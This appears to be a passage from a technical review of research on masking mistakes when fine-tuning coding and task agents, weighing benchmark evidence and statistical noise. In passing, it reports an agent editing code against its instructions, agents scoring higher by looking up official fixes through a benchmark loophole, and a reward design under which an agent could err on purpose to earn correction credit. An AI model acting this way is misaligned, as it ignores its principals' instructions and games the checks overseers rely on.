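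The largest gain in the table came from training on failed runs alone, without masking the mistakes. This raised the student from 7.0% to 27.7%, which is 20.7 of the 25.2 points between the worst arm and the best. JetBrains Research explains the gain by separating two things a student learns from a stronger teacher. One is better ways to reason and use tools, which failed runs also contain. The other is which actions lead to a working fix, which only successful runs show reliably.

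### Which comparisons isolate the mask?

Two pairs in the table use the same runs and differ only in the mask. Masking raised the score from 27.7% to 29.7% with unresolved runs alone, and from 28.5% to 32.2% with the mix of resolved and unresolved runs.

The first of these gains looks too large, because the blog post's table uses the lowest of three scores for training on the unmasked unresolved runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports all three scores, 28.8%, 27.7% and 29.1%, along with 29.8% and 29.5% for two trainings with the mask. It estimates the gain at 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.8. This is the best available estimate of the effect of a critic's mask, because it accounts for differences between trainings as well as between test runs.

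The most relevant comparison for a developer is between training on resolved runs alone, which scored 30.9%, and training on the same runs plus masked failures, which scored 32.2%. This doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because the second arm had twice as many runs. No arm used 10,000 resolved runs, so it is unknown whether adding more successes would have worked better than adding masked failures. More data was not enough by itself, though, since the score fell to 28.5% when JetBrains Research added the same failures without a mask.

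Tao and colleagues, by contrast, found that unsuccessful runs helped. Adding 4,000 partial successes raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 41.0% to 42.2%, even though an error-message rule would have missed most of the bad fixes. In every run they used, the teacher had found the right file. Choosing which failed runs to keep is cruder than having a critic judge each step, but it may provide some of the same benefit.

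Another arm in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* complicates the case for masking. It used the same 10,000 runs as the best arm but also masked the mistakes that the critic found in successful runs. It scored 29.4% (standard deviation 1.6 points), which is 2.8 points below the best arm and 1.5 points below training on resolved runs without masking.

One possible reason that masking mistakes in successful runs hurts is that a mistaken step can still contribute to the solution. In the nine-step example, which succeeded, the agent broke its instructions by changing the code early in step 4, but an early edit can contain part of the fix that eventually works. Masking it would remove a useful training target. A rule based on error messages is less likely to do this, since a command that fails outright seldom contributes much to the solution. This would explain why Tao and colleagues saw gains even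 though most of the runs in which they masked steps were successful. Neither study tests this explanation.

The critic also caught only 28% of the harmful steps. If 24% of the steps in failed runs are harmful, the mask correctly covers about 7% of all steps in those runs ($0.24 \times 0.28 \approx 0.07$), and the model still trains on the remaining harmful steps, about 17% of the total, as if they were good. A better critic might therefore produce a larger gain. Masking so few steps also limits how much weight shifts onto the remaining tokens, the problem raised earlier. If steps are of similar length and the critic masks few good ones, removing 7% of the tokens raises the weight of the others by about 8% at most.

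JetBrains Research describes the critic's strictness as a balance. A lenient critic leaves harmful steps in the loss, so the result drifts towards that of the naive mix, while a strict one masks so many useful steps that the model can learn little from the failed runs. Developers can adjust the strictness through the critic's instructions, or by asking it for a confidence score and setting a threshold, but they have to do this again for each dataset. If they choose the setting using scores on the test benchmark, those scores will overstate how well the method works.

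### How much of the gain could be chance?

A score on 500 tasks is an estimate of how often the agent would solve tasks of this kind. For a single run with a true success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. The gap between two independent scores near 42% has a standard error of about 3.1 points. On this reckoning, the two-point gain of the 8-billion-parameter SWE-Lego model is well within what chance would produce.

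That slightly overstates the uncertainty, because both models attempted the same 500 tasks. A hard task is hard for both, so some of the variation cancels. The remaining uncertainty depends on the number of tasks that only one model solves. Suppose the masked model solves 60 tasks that the unmasked one fails, and fails 50 that the unmasked one solves. The net gain is 10 tasks, or 2.0 points, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{110} \approx 10.5$ tasks, or 2.1 points. A gain of 10 tasks would reach two standard errors, a common threshold, only if the models disagreed on about 25 tasks or fewer.

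They almost certainly differ on more tasks, because even two runs of the same model can produce different results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two sets of agent software. Scores from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose its most probable token. If the outcomes of different tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that two runs of the same model have different outcomes on about 110 of the 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

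Tao and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so each of their four gaps is weak evidence. Together they are stronger evidence, because all four favour the mask, by an average of 2.4 points. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of that average is about 1.1, so the average is a little over two standard errors from zero. This is optimistic, because 1.5 is the low end of what Bjarnason and colleagues found and the calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

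JetBrains Research repeated the test seven times, so a standard deviation of 1.6 points gives a standard error of 0.6 for each average and about 0.9 for the difference between two averages. The 3.7-point gain in the mixed data and the 2.8-point loss from masking successful runs are therefore both hard to dismiss as noise. The 1.3-point advantage over training on resolved runs alone is not clearly different from zero.

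But testing one trained model seven times doesn't show how much the results would vary if the model were trained again. The three unmasked trainings in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* differ by up to 1.4 points, which is more than the 1.3-point advantage. Repeated trainings are therefore more informative than further tests of the same model, but they are also much more expensive, which probably explains why they are rare.

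An independent test found smaller effects. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), researchers at the National University of Singapore, Microsoft Research Asia and two other universities tested the SWE-Lego mask on successful runs from two teachers. They trained two Qwen2.5-Coder students on each teacher's runs, with and without the mask, which gives four comparisons on matched data.

| Student and teacher | SWE-bench Verified, no mask → mask | SWE-bench Lite, no mask → mask |
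|---|---|---|
| 32B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 39.6 → 40.6 | 28.7 → 28.7 |
| 32B, GLM-5 | 38.4 → 38.8 | 31.6 → 32.3 |
| 14B, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.0 → 36.2 | 22.0 → 22.7 |
| 14B, GLM-5 | 34.8 → 35.4 | 24.3 → 25.3 |

Lite is another version of the benchmark, with 300 tasks. Masking scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, but the average gain is only about 0.6 points on each benchmark, from a single run per task. The paper calls the gains "at most marginal". Masking also changed the average cost per task by no more than three cents.

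This test might understate the effect of masking. The mask was a baseline for the researchers' own method, so they had little incentive to optimize it. They also describe masking any turn followed by a tool error. If that included scripts written to reproduce a bug, they masked some of the steps that Tao and colleagues deliberately kept. The student models and training runs also differed between the two studies.

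The two sets of results are compatible, given the noise in both. The mask adds an average of 1.5 points over all eight pairs on SWE-bench Verified, four from each study, which is close to the 1.1 points from the repeated trainings with a critic. One to two points seems a reasonable estimate of the effect of masks of this kind, except for critic labels applied to successful runs.

### Does the benchmark still support these comparisons?

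OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or task description for 59.4% of the audited tasks. Some tests required details that the issue didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

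Those faults affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. They distort the two models' scores more than the difference between them, because a task that rejects correct solutions will usually count as a failure for both. If both models failed all 82, a gain of 10 tasks would be 2.0 points on the full 500 but 2.4 on the remaining 418. The faulty tasks therefore make a real difference look slightly smaller, but give no obvious advantage to either model.

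OpenAI's other objection was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks and their solutions during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from memory. The audit did not cover the Qwen models used in the masking studies. If those models had also memorised solutions, both arms of a comparison would have started with the same advantage, so most of it would cancel out. Some difference may remain, because fine-tuning might change how readily a model recalls what it has seen.

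Comparisons between studies are much less reliable than comparisons within one. The best SWE-Lego model scored 52.6% and the best *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* model 32.2%, but we can't tell from these scores whether rules work better than critics, because the studies used different base models, training runs and agent software, and the base models may have memorised different amounts.

The version of the test environment can affect scores more than masking does. Older copies of the benchmark contained later versions of the project's code, so an agent could look up the official fix in the project's history. Tao and colleagues tested their final models with and without this loophole. It raised the smaller model's score by 2.2 points and the larger one's by 5.0, compared with 2.0 and 2.2 for masking. Their comparison of training methods uses the version without the loophole.

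These results don't show that a masked agent is better at software engineering in general. All the tasks come from a small number of open-source Python projects, and the score measures only whether the final change passed, not how many mistakes the agent made or corrected along the way. An agent could gain two points by making fewer bad tool calls, by recovering from them faster, or through an unrelated side effect of training.

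### Masking in laboratories' training recipes

Developers have adopted masking without waiting for stronger evidence. *GLM-5* describes masking errors during supervised fine-tuning, for which the model's developers also used rejection sampling and reinforcement learning to improve the data. The paper's account of this stage does not compare results with and without the mask, so it is evidence that a large developer considers masking worthwhile, but not of how much it helps.

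Masking's contribution to GLM-5 is also hard to judge because the model went through several stages of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Those stages could correct many of the habits that masking is meant to prevent, so an early advantage of one or two points might disappear. The advantage might also grow, if a model that starts with better habits explores more productively. The SWE-Lego and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* results don't show which is more likely, because both come from fine-tuning alone.

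In the published recipes, the choice of training data matters far more than the mask. Training on the SWE-Lego runs raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 23.2% to 48.8% before Tao and colleagues added the mask or the curriculum. *From Patches to Trajectories* proposes using each task's official fix to guide the construction of better runs, and this method scored 50.4% where masking scored 40.6%. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes only the routine mask on tool outputs, yet reports 52.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model, about ten points above the 8-billion-parameter SWE-Lego model. The base models and data differ, so this last comparison is loose, but the gap is several times larger than any plausible effect of the mask. The advantage of masking is its low cost. Masking with a rule needs no new runs or extra model, and masking with a critic cost JetBrains Research a few hundred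 dollars.

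## Does a model learn to recover from mistakes it is not trained to make?

Models probably do learn to recover from mistakes they are not trained to make. Agents trained on corrections, with the mistakes masked, usually score higher than agents trained only on clean runs. But a higher score can also come from making fewer mistakes, and published results rarely separate this from better recovery. The effect of the mask itself is less certain. Removing it barely changed the average score in one study and cut it by a third in another.

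The coding agents described above trained on whatever mistakes happened to occur in recorded runs. Other developers deliberately build training examples that each contain a masked mistake, the environment's feedback and a correction.

### How STeP builds its training data

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, proposed a method called STeP for small agents. They tested it in three text-based simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), school science experiments (SciWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The student was LLaMA2-7B-chat, and the method has five steps:

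1. They fine-tune the student on half of about 5,600 successful expert runs. This produces a weak agent that can at least write valid commands.
2. The weak agent attempts the tasks from the other half. After each step, a much larger teacher model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, reads the task, the history, the step and the environment's reply, and judges whether the step was right.
3. If the step was wrong, the teacher flags its reasoning and action. The teacher then writes the next step in the first person, explaining what went wrong and choosing a better action. The environment carries out that action, and the weak agent continues.
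4. Chen and colleagues keep the runs that completed the task and contain a correction, and drop those with many mistakes. This left 708 runs.
5. They go back to the original student and train it on the first half of the expert runs plus these 708, with a mask of 0 on the flagged reasoning and actions.

In one example, the agent has to buy a beige bath brush for less than $40. It clicks on the green version, and the shop offers to sell it. In its step, the teacher notes that green doesn't match the request and clicks on beige. A rule that looks for error messages would have missed this mistake.

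The finished record leaves out the teacher's flag, so the agent appears to have caught its own mistake. The student therefore has to learn to tell from the history alone when to reflect. The training data also includes many ordinary steps that follow good ones, which should teach the student when to continue without reflecting.

### What did the mask add?

The table gives the average reward for each version, from 0 to 1. "Seen" tasks resemble the training tasks and "unseen" ones do not.

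| Training data | WebShop | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | SciWorld seen | SciWorld unseen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the expert runs | 0.555 | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.541 | 0.624 |
| All the expert runs | 0.565 | 0.688 | 0.652 | 0.650 | 0.611 | 0.636 |
| Half, plus 708 corrected runs, no mask | 0.595 | 0.816 | 0.719 | 0.620 | 0.576 | 0.665 |
| Half, plus 708 corrected runs, masked | 0.618 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.664 | 0.660 | 0.672 |

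Most of the gain came from the corrected runs, not the mask. Without a mask, they raised the average from 0.624 to 0.665, whereas about 2,800 additional expert runs raised it only to 0.636. The mask added another 0.007. (The five masked scores actually average 0.675, which would make the gain 0.010.)

That small average includes two larger differences in opposite directions. The mask raised the score on SciWorld's unseen tasks by 0.084, but on ALFWorld's seen tasks the unmasked model scored 0.100 higher, a difference of about 14 of 140 tasks. If the two ALFWorld scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.05, so a gap this large would be unlikely, though possible, by chance alone.

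Chen and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld tolerates wrong actions, which lets the unmasked model explore more widely. This is plausible for a search task, since looking in the wrong cupboard uses up only one turn. But the two models tied on the unseen ALFWorld tasks, which should be just as tolerant. The teacher may instead have flagged reasonable searches as mistakes, in which case the mask removed useful targets. ALFWorld scores also vary considerably with the mix of training data. A model trained only on ALFWorld's expert runs scored 0.822, well above the model trained on expert runs from all three simulations.

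LLaMA2-7B dates from 2023, and the whole recipe helped newer models less. It raised the average from 0.657 to 0.670 for LLaMA3-8B and from 0.583 to 0.589 for Mistral-7B, and both models got worse at SciWorld. The mask comparison covers only LLaMA2-7B, so it is weak evidence of how much a current model would gain.

### A larger effect in AgentRefine

The mask mattered much more in *AgentRefine*, a study by Fu, He and colleagues (2025). They had GPT-4o invent a small world, a task and a set of valid commands, then write a whole run in which it played both the agent and the environment. The worlds contained distracting places and objects to make mistakes likely. If a run had fewer than two corrected mistakes, GPT-4o had to write it again.

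They then trained a Llama 3 model on 8,000 examples in four ways and tested it in five simulated environments. The averages below weight each environment equally. "Progress" is the share of a task's key stages that the agent reached.

| Training data | Loss on mistakes | Loss on corrections | Tasks solved | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes and corrections | No | Yes | 24.0% | 42.0% |
| Mistakes and corrections | No | No | 19.9% | 36.1% |
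| Runs without mistakes | – | – | 19.4% | 35.2% |
| Mistakes and corrections | Yes | Yes | 13.9% | 28.2% |

The second and third rows are almost equal, so reading mistakes and corrections in context brought little benefit unless the model also trained on the corrections. The model in the last row, which trained on both the mistakes and the corrections, did worse than one that had never seen a mistake.

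Fu and colleagues report that leaving the mistakes unmasked caused a drop of nearly 75% on SciWorld, but their table shows drops of 57% in tasks solved and 43% in progress. The effect is still large, and progress fell in all five environments. They note that this result contradicts earlier work by Ye and colleagues, who pretrained a model on errors without needing a mask.

This result also weakens the explanation that ALFWorld tolerates errors. Without the mask, the AgentRefine model's success on ALFWorld fell from 48.5% to 29.9%. One relevant difference between the studies is that Chen and colleagues trained on ALFWorld and Fu and colleagues didn't. A model might benefit from imitating a weak agent's search habits in familiar rooms, but not from imitating invented mistakes from other environments.

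The mask may have had so little effect on STeP's average because only about one in five runs in its final training set contains any mistakes, whereas every AgentRefine run contains at least two. If so, a mask helps most when developers deliberately fill their data with mistakes.

### Wrong answers, wrong branches and spoiled images

Three methods from 2026 apply the same idea to other kinds of mistake.

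In Han and colleagues' method for mathematics, the mistake is a complete wrong solution written by one of several models. They call their mask "selective loss masking". The teacher first tries to repair the solution locally and starts over only if that fails. The data also includes correct first answers, each followed by a critique that approves it and an end-of-text token. This also trains the model to stop after a correct answer.

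They tested the mask on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and report that removing it lowered the score on every benchmark. The results appear only in a chart without numbers, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Their tests of self-assessment come closer to measuring part of recovery, because an agent has to notice a mistake before it can fix it. The 7-billion-parameter model judged its own answers correctly 56% of the time before training, 72% after fine-tuning and 87% after a first stage of reinforcement learning. The share of approved answers that were right rose from 41% to 75%. But the share of right answers it rejected also rose, from 7% to 16% after fine-tuning and then to 24%.

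These figures probably exclude some failed outputs. By these figures, 84% of the first answers assessed on the MATH500 benchmark after fine-tuning were right, yet the same model's final accuracy on the whole benchmark was 74.2%. The figures also reflect the whole training recipe, so they don't isolate the effect of the mask.

The video agent in *Searching Videos as Trees* makes a different kind of mistake, zooming into a segment that doesn't contain the evidence. During data generation, a controller follows the segment that a vision-language model scores as most relevant. If that segment is wrong, the controller either backs out or goes deeper, but it must back out after two consecutive turns in a wrong branch. In one of the paper's main experiments, removing these detours from the training data lowered the agent's accuracy on the CG-Bench benchmark from 36.4% to 31.3% and its score for locating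 the evidence from 16.8 to 10.4. None of the main experiments removes the mask.

The drop in the second measure is surprisingly large. An untrained agent with the same actions scored 12.8, so training on perfect searches left the agent worse at locating evidence than no training. An agent that couldn't backtrack scored 14.4, so a lack of recovery can't fully explain the drop. Perhaps an agent that has only seen perfect searches uses its backtracking actions badly when it reaches an unfamiliar position.

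Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back to Move Forward*, trained an agent to fix images that don't match a detailed request. When the agent uses an editing tool to correct the number of candles, for example, the tool might also change their colour. A separate checker scores every image against each requirement, and an edit counts as good if it improved the image it started from. Edits that made the image worse stay in the history with the checker's verdict but are excluded from the loss. The agent can then return to an earlier image instead of repairing the latest one.

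Fine-tuning on 3,473 selected actions raised the agent's score on the GenEval2 benchmark from 49.7 to 81.5. That gain is for the whole recipe, and the main experiments don't compare training with and without the loss on failed edits, so they can't show whether masking that loss was necessary.

### Whose mistakes should be in the context?

Teaching an agent to recover from a mistake is most useful if the agent will later make a similar one. In principle, this favours teaching recovery from the agent's own mistakes, as in DAgger.

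Planted mistakes are the easiest to produce and can cover many situations, but they reflect what their author thinks a mistake looks like. In AgentRefine, GPT-4o also writes the environment's replies, such as "Error: Invalid command format." Real environments often give less explicit feedback, as the bath brush example shows. An agent that has learned to respond to explicit error messages may not notice a mistake that doesn't produce one.

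A model can mislabel turns even when the same kind of model wrote them. Fu and colleagues asked people to check 50 turns that the model had marked as mistakes and 50 that it had marked as good. They agreed with 41 of the "mistake" labels and 47 of the "good" labels, so nearly one in five of the turns masked as mistakes in this small sample was acceptable.

The planted detours in the video data are probably close to the errors the agent itself would make. Qwen3-VL-8B scores the segments, and the agent is built on the same model. The controller goes wrong where that model's judgement is wrong.

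A stronger teacher makes fewer mistakes and may fail only on hard cases, so its runs contain few examples of the basic errors that a small student makes. The image agent's training data includes failed edits by GPT-5.5, but this drawback may matter less there because many of the failures probably come from the editing tool, which the student also uses.

STeP and the on-policy expert corrections of Lauffer and colleagues both use mistakes by an earlier version of the student, but only STeP uses a judge to find them. In on-policy expert corrections, an expert model takes over from the student at a random turn between 0 and 30. In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. The expert gets no indication that another model wrote the earlier turns, so nothing prompts it to apologise or reflect. The student's training examples therefore contain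 good next actions after a poor start, rather than a written analysis of what went wrong.

Lauffer and colleagues report that training on this data beat training on ordinary expert runs by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Their larger model solved 40.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for the SWE-smith model when they tested it themselves. The SWE-smith paper reports 40.2% for the same model, so Lauffer and colleagues' model leads only if one uses their own test result for SWE-smith.

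The gain may not come from learning to recover. Because the switch is random, many of the student's opening turns are good. The training may simply accustom the student to continuing from histories in its own style, whether or not those histories contain mistakes. Splitting the data by whether the opening contained a serious mistake would help distinguish these explanations.

The student's own mistakes can also be unsuitable for training. Small models often get stuck in loops, so Lauffer and colleagues discard any run in which the agent repeats an identical action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a row. Their paper, *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, describes such filters as essential for stable training. A mask already removes the direct loss on loops in the student's part of the run, but the expert might continue a loop that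 it finds in the history, and the model is trained on the expert's turns.

In theory, the student's own mistakes therefore look like the best source, provided a developer filters out the worst ones. The experiments don't establish this, because they differ in tasks, models and labels as well as in whose mistakes they use. The student's mistakes also go out of date as it improves. DAgger deals with this by collecting new runs after each round of training, whereas STeP collects runs only once.

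### Recovery and first errors are different measures

Suppose a fraction $e$ of an agent's runs contain a serious mistake, and the agent recovers in a fraction $r$ of those. If it always succeeds when it makes no serious mistake, its success rate is

$$S = 1 - e(1 - r)$$

The same improvement in $S$ can then come from very different agents:

| Agent | Runs with a serious mistake ($e$) | Recovery rate ($r$) | Success rate ($S$) |
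|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Makes fewer mistakes | 40% | 20% | 68% |
| Recovers more often | 50% | 36% | 68% |
| Makes more mistakes but recovers much more often | 60% | 47% | 68% |

A benchmark that records only success can't distinguish the last three. The difference hardly matters when a mistake means opening the wrong file, but it matters a great deal when a mistake could delete data or send an email, because recovering afterward doesn't undo the harm.

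The video study gives the most direct figures on recovery. The agent backtracked in roughly 60% of its searches, and in 42.7% of those it then reached a segment containing the evidence. A version trained on the same data to select time ranges directly corrected itself in 7–15% of searches, although self-correction had to be defined differently for that version.

These rates don't measure how often an agent makes a first error. An agent may backtrack because it entered a wrong segment or because it wrongly abandoned a good one, so a high rate could reflect frequent mistakes as much as a tendency to correct them. STeP's main results don't separate how often the agent makes mistakes from how often it recovers either. They give the average reward and the share of tasks that the agent finished within its limits, which was 75.4% with the mask and 75.3% without.

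Fu and colleagues reworded ALFWorld's commands without changing their meaning, which makes first errors more likely because memorised commands fail. Agent-FLAN, an earlier agent trained on ALFWorld, solved 67.2% of the tasks with the original wording but between 1.5% and 52.2% with five rewordings. In one example, it received the reply "Nothing happens" and then repeated the same command. The AgentRefine agent solved 44.8% with the original wording and between 44.8% and 54.5% with the rewordings. These results are consistent with better recovery, but the AgentRefine agent had never trained on ALFWorld, so it had no memorised commands that could fail.

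A cleaner test of recovery would start differently trained students from the same failed histories, so that the result would not depend on how often each student fails in the first place. Wang and colleagues used shared failed histories to study a related question about their image agent. They took 200 histories in which the teacher had not satisfied the request after three attempts and gave the teacher two more. The final score averaged 55.2 when the teacher could choose which earlier image to edit, compared with 50.2 when it had to edit the latest one.

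To measure first errors, a developer would start fresh runs, have the same critic judge every agent, and stop counting at the first serious mistake. Recovery rates from these runs can mislead, because an agent that no longer makes easy mistakes has only hard ones to recover from. Its recovery rate may therefore fall even though it has improved.

### Could an agent learn to err first?

An agent trained on thousands of runs in which a mistake comes before a good correction might learn to make the mistake and then correct it. Ordinary fine-tuning without a mask trains the model on this whole sequence, which may partly explain the last row of the AgentRefine table. Masking the mistake removes the direct training to make it, but training on the other tokens can still affect how likely the model is to make it, because the same weights produce both. The correction can also repeat some of the flawed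 content. STeP's reflections, for example, describe the mistake before correcting it, and the model is trained on that description.

The fine-tuning results neither confirm nor rule out this effect. In AgentRefine, the model trained on masked mistakes made slightly less progress on ALFWorld than the model trained on clean runs (61.5% against 65.2%), though it did better in the other four environments. Either a small rise in first errors or chance could produce that pattern. The Qwen models' scores fell after Han and colleagues fine-tuned them, which is also compatible with more first errors, but Llama 3.1's average rose from 24.71 to 29.22 at the same stage.

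Mixing in runs where the first attempt succeeds, as both STeP and the mathematics method do, is a simple precaution. The loss then still covers good first attempts, and the model sees examples in which nothing needs correcting.

Reinforcement learning creates a greater risk, because many methods reward only the final result. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at a task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose only one of eight attempts succeeds, and it gives a wrong answer before correcting it. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, that attempt's advantage is $(1 - 0.125)/0.331 \approx 2.6$. Standard GRPO applies this advantage to every token in the attempt, so training makes both the wrong first answer and the correction more likely.

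Averaged over many attempts, training still makes a mistake less likely if it lowers the chance of success. But a mistake that the agent can always correct does not lower the reward, so training does not make it less likely. A bonus for successful corrections would be worse, since an agent could get more reward by answering wrongly and then fixing the answer than by answering correctly the first time.

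The reward values Han and colleagues list avoid this problem. Excluding the formatting reward, a right first answer with no revision earns 1, while a wrong answer followed by a successful revision earns 0.9. They describe the revision reward as encouraging successful corrections, but it is −0.1 for a successful revision and −0.3 for a failed one, so it encourages corrections only relative to failed revisions. The small penalty for successful revisions matters more because their second stage of reinforcement learning no longer masks any part of the run.

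Wang and colleagues instead changed how training assigns credit. Their image agent always submits the best image it has made, so a bad edit only uses up one of its five attempts. After fine-tuning, standard GRPO lowered the score from 81.5 to 80.3. A modified version, which gives no credit to edits that made the image worse in otherwise successful runs, raised it to 84.3. The 4-point difference fits their concern that standard GRPO reinforces bad edits, but they would need to count bad edits before and after training to confirm it.

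## Is the mask needed, or does a model avoid the mistakes without it?

A model can learn to avoid the mistakes in its training data without a mask. In a 2024 experiment, small models trained from scratch on text full of corrected mistakes were as accurate without a mask as with one. But the conditions were favourable. The mistakes varied, each was corrected immediately, training was long, and decoding favoured the most probable next step. Fine-tuning in practice often lacks one or more of these conditions.

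### Planted mistakes in synthetic mathematics

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2*, used a program to write word problems about quantities that depend on each other, such as the numbers of backpacks in different schools. The arithmetic is trivial, so the difficulty is computing the quantities in a workable order. Each sentence of a solution names one quantity and computes it. The typical mistake is to name a quantity before computing the values it depends on.

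The program can plant this mistake. At the start of each sentence, with probability $p$, it inserts a quantity that isn't ready, followed by a special marker that means "go back". It then draws again, so several mistakes can occur in a row. On average there are $p/(1-p)$ mistakes before each correct sentence, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.2$ and 1 at $p = 0.5$. In the masked version, the loss skips the wrong quantity but still covers the marker.

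The models used the 12-layer GPT-2 architecture and trained on about 39 billion tokens of easier problems or 52 billion tokens of harder ones. Within each problem set, every model trained on the same number of tokens, so models whose data contained mistakes trained on fewer problems. Many test problems needed more operations than any training problem, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was right. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

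| Mistake rate $p$ | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean data) | 91.8 | – |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

Training on more mistakes led to higher accuracy, and masking them made almost no difference to the average. On one of the hardest tests, accuracy rose from 78.3% with clean data to 94.5% without a mask and 93.2% with one. On other tests at the same mistake rate, the masked and unmasked models differed by up to 4.5 points in either direction.

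The models also made far fewer mistakes than their training solutions contained. At $p = 0.2$, the unmasked model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, whereas a 20-sentence training solution would contain about five mistakes. At $p = 0.5$, the highest rate, it went back two to four times, compared with about 20 mistakes in such a training solution. Masking made the model err less often at this rate but barely changed its final accuracy.

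Ye and colleagues decoded both greedily, always taking the most probable token, and with a beam search that sampled while keeping four candidate solutions. For each test they reported the best result across two training runs and both decoding methods, so the table doesn't show how the models would behave under plain sampling.

One variant failed when mistakes were frequent, and the mask didn't help. Real data doesn't come with a program that can identify wrong steps, so Ye and colleagues tried a simpler substitute, inserting a later step of the correct solution as the "mistake". Sometimes that step was already valid. At a rate of 0.1, accuracy was still high (95.5% without a mask, 95.3% with one), but at 0.5 it fell to 74.6% and 73.1%. A likely reason is that the model learned to go back from valid steps. The mask wouldn't prevent this, because it leaves the "go back" marker in the loss.

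### Adding the mistakes only at fine-tuning

Ye and colleagues then took models pretrained on clean solutions and fine-tuned them on the corrected mistakes. They mostly used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small update to some of the weight matrices. Each update is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is called the rank. For a 768 by 768 matrix, full fine-tuning can change 589,824 numbers, while a rank-4 update has only 6,144.

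| Training on corrected mistakes, $p = 0.2$ | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 89.6 | 92.0 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 91.8 | 92.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| Training from scratch | 96.2 | 96.3 |

LoRA did not significantly improve on the clean model's score of 91.8% at any rank, and at low ranks without a mask it made the model worse. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues conclude that models should learn error correction during pretraining.

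The same results weaken the claim that masking is unnecessary. The mask helped at every LoRA rank tested, by 5.3 points at rank 4 and by about one point at the highest ranks. Perhaps a small update can easily make premature quantities more probable everywhere, but has too little capacity to learn when each one is ready. This is an inference that the experiments don't test.

A small probe trained on the clean model's internal states could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready. But when Ye and colleagues made the model retry sentences the probe flagged, accuracy on a hard test rose only from 78% to 80%, compared with 95% after pretraining on corrected mistakes. The model seems to have lacked a way to find a different step, even when the probe caught a mistake.

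Real models show a similar gap. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. They planted mistakes in one in five training solutions, masked every mistake, and followed each with an admission and the right step. Compared with clean training, this raised accuracy by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by roughly 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

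The models had learned to correct the planted mistakes but not natural ones. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of planted mistakes, but only 40% of those made by a version of itself trained on clean solutions. In a quarter of its failures, it repeated the wrong step. Yet the planted mistakes included exact copies of at least 95% of the natural ones. Sampling at higher temperatures didn't change the correction rates much. Wu and colleagues had no unmasked version, so their result doesn't directly show whether the mask helped, but it does show that a model trained with masking can still be poor at recovery.

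A small pilot in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) suggests the same. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got better at predicting verified corrections on held-out problems, but didn't reliably get better at recovering from errors. The pilot had only 20 to 25 test questions per model, and the models already answered 86–92% of them correctly before this training.

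Still, a model pretrained only on flawless solutions is artificial. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports some self-correction in every model it tested, from 7 to 671 billion parameters. Fine-tuning such models might only have to strengthen an existing skill, which should be easier than teaching a new one.

### When should an unmasked mistake do little harm?

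This explanation is mostly inferred from how the training loss works, though Ye and colleagues give a similar one in a footnote. A well-trained model's probabilities approach the frequencies in its data. Suppose half the recorded steps in some situation are wrong, with the mistakes spread evenly over ten options. Each wrong option then gets a probability of 5% and the right one gets 50%, so greedy decoding still picks the right step. If the mistake is always the same one, it also gets 50%, and greedy decoding could pick either.

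More generally, with a mistake rate $p$ spread evenly over $n$ wrong options, a single right option stays the most probable as long as

$$1 - p > \frac{p}{n}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < \frac{n}{n+1}$$

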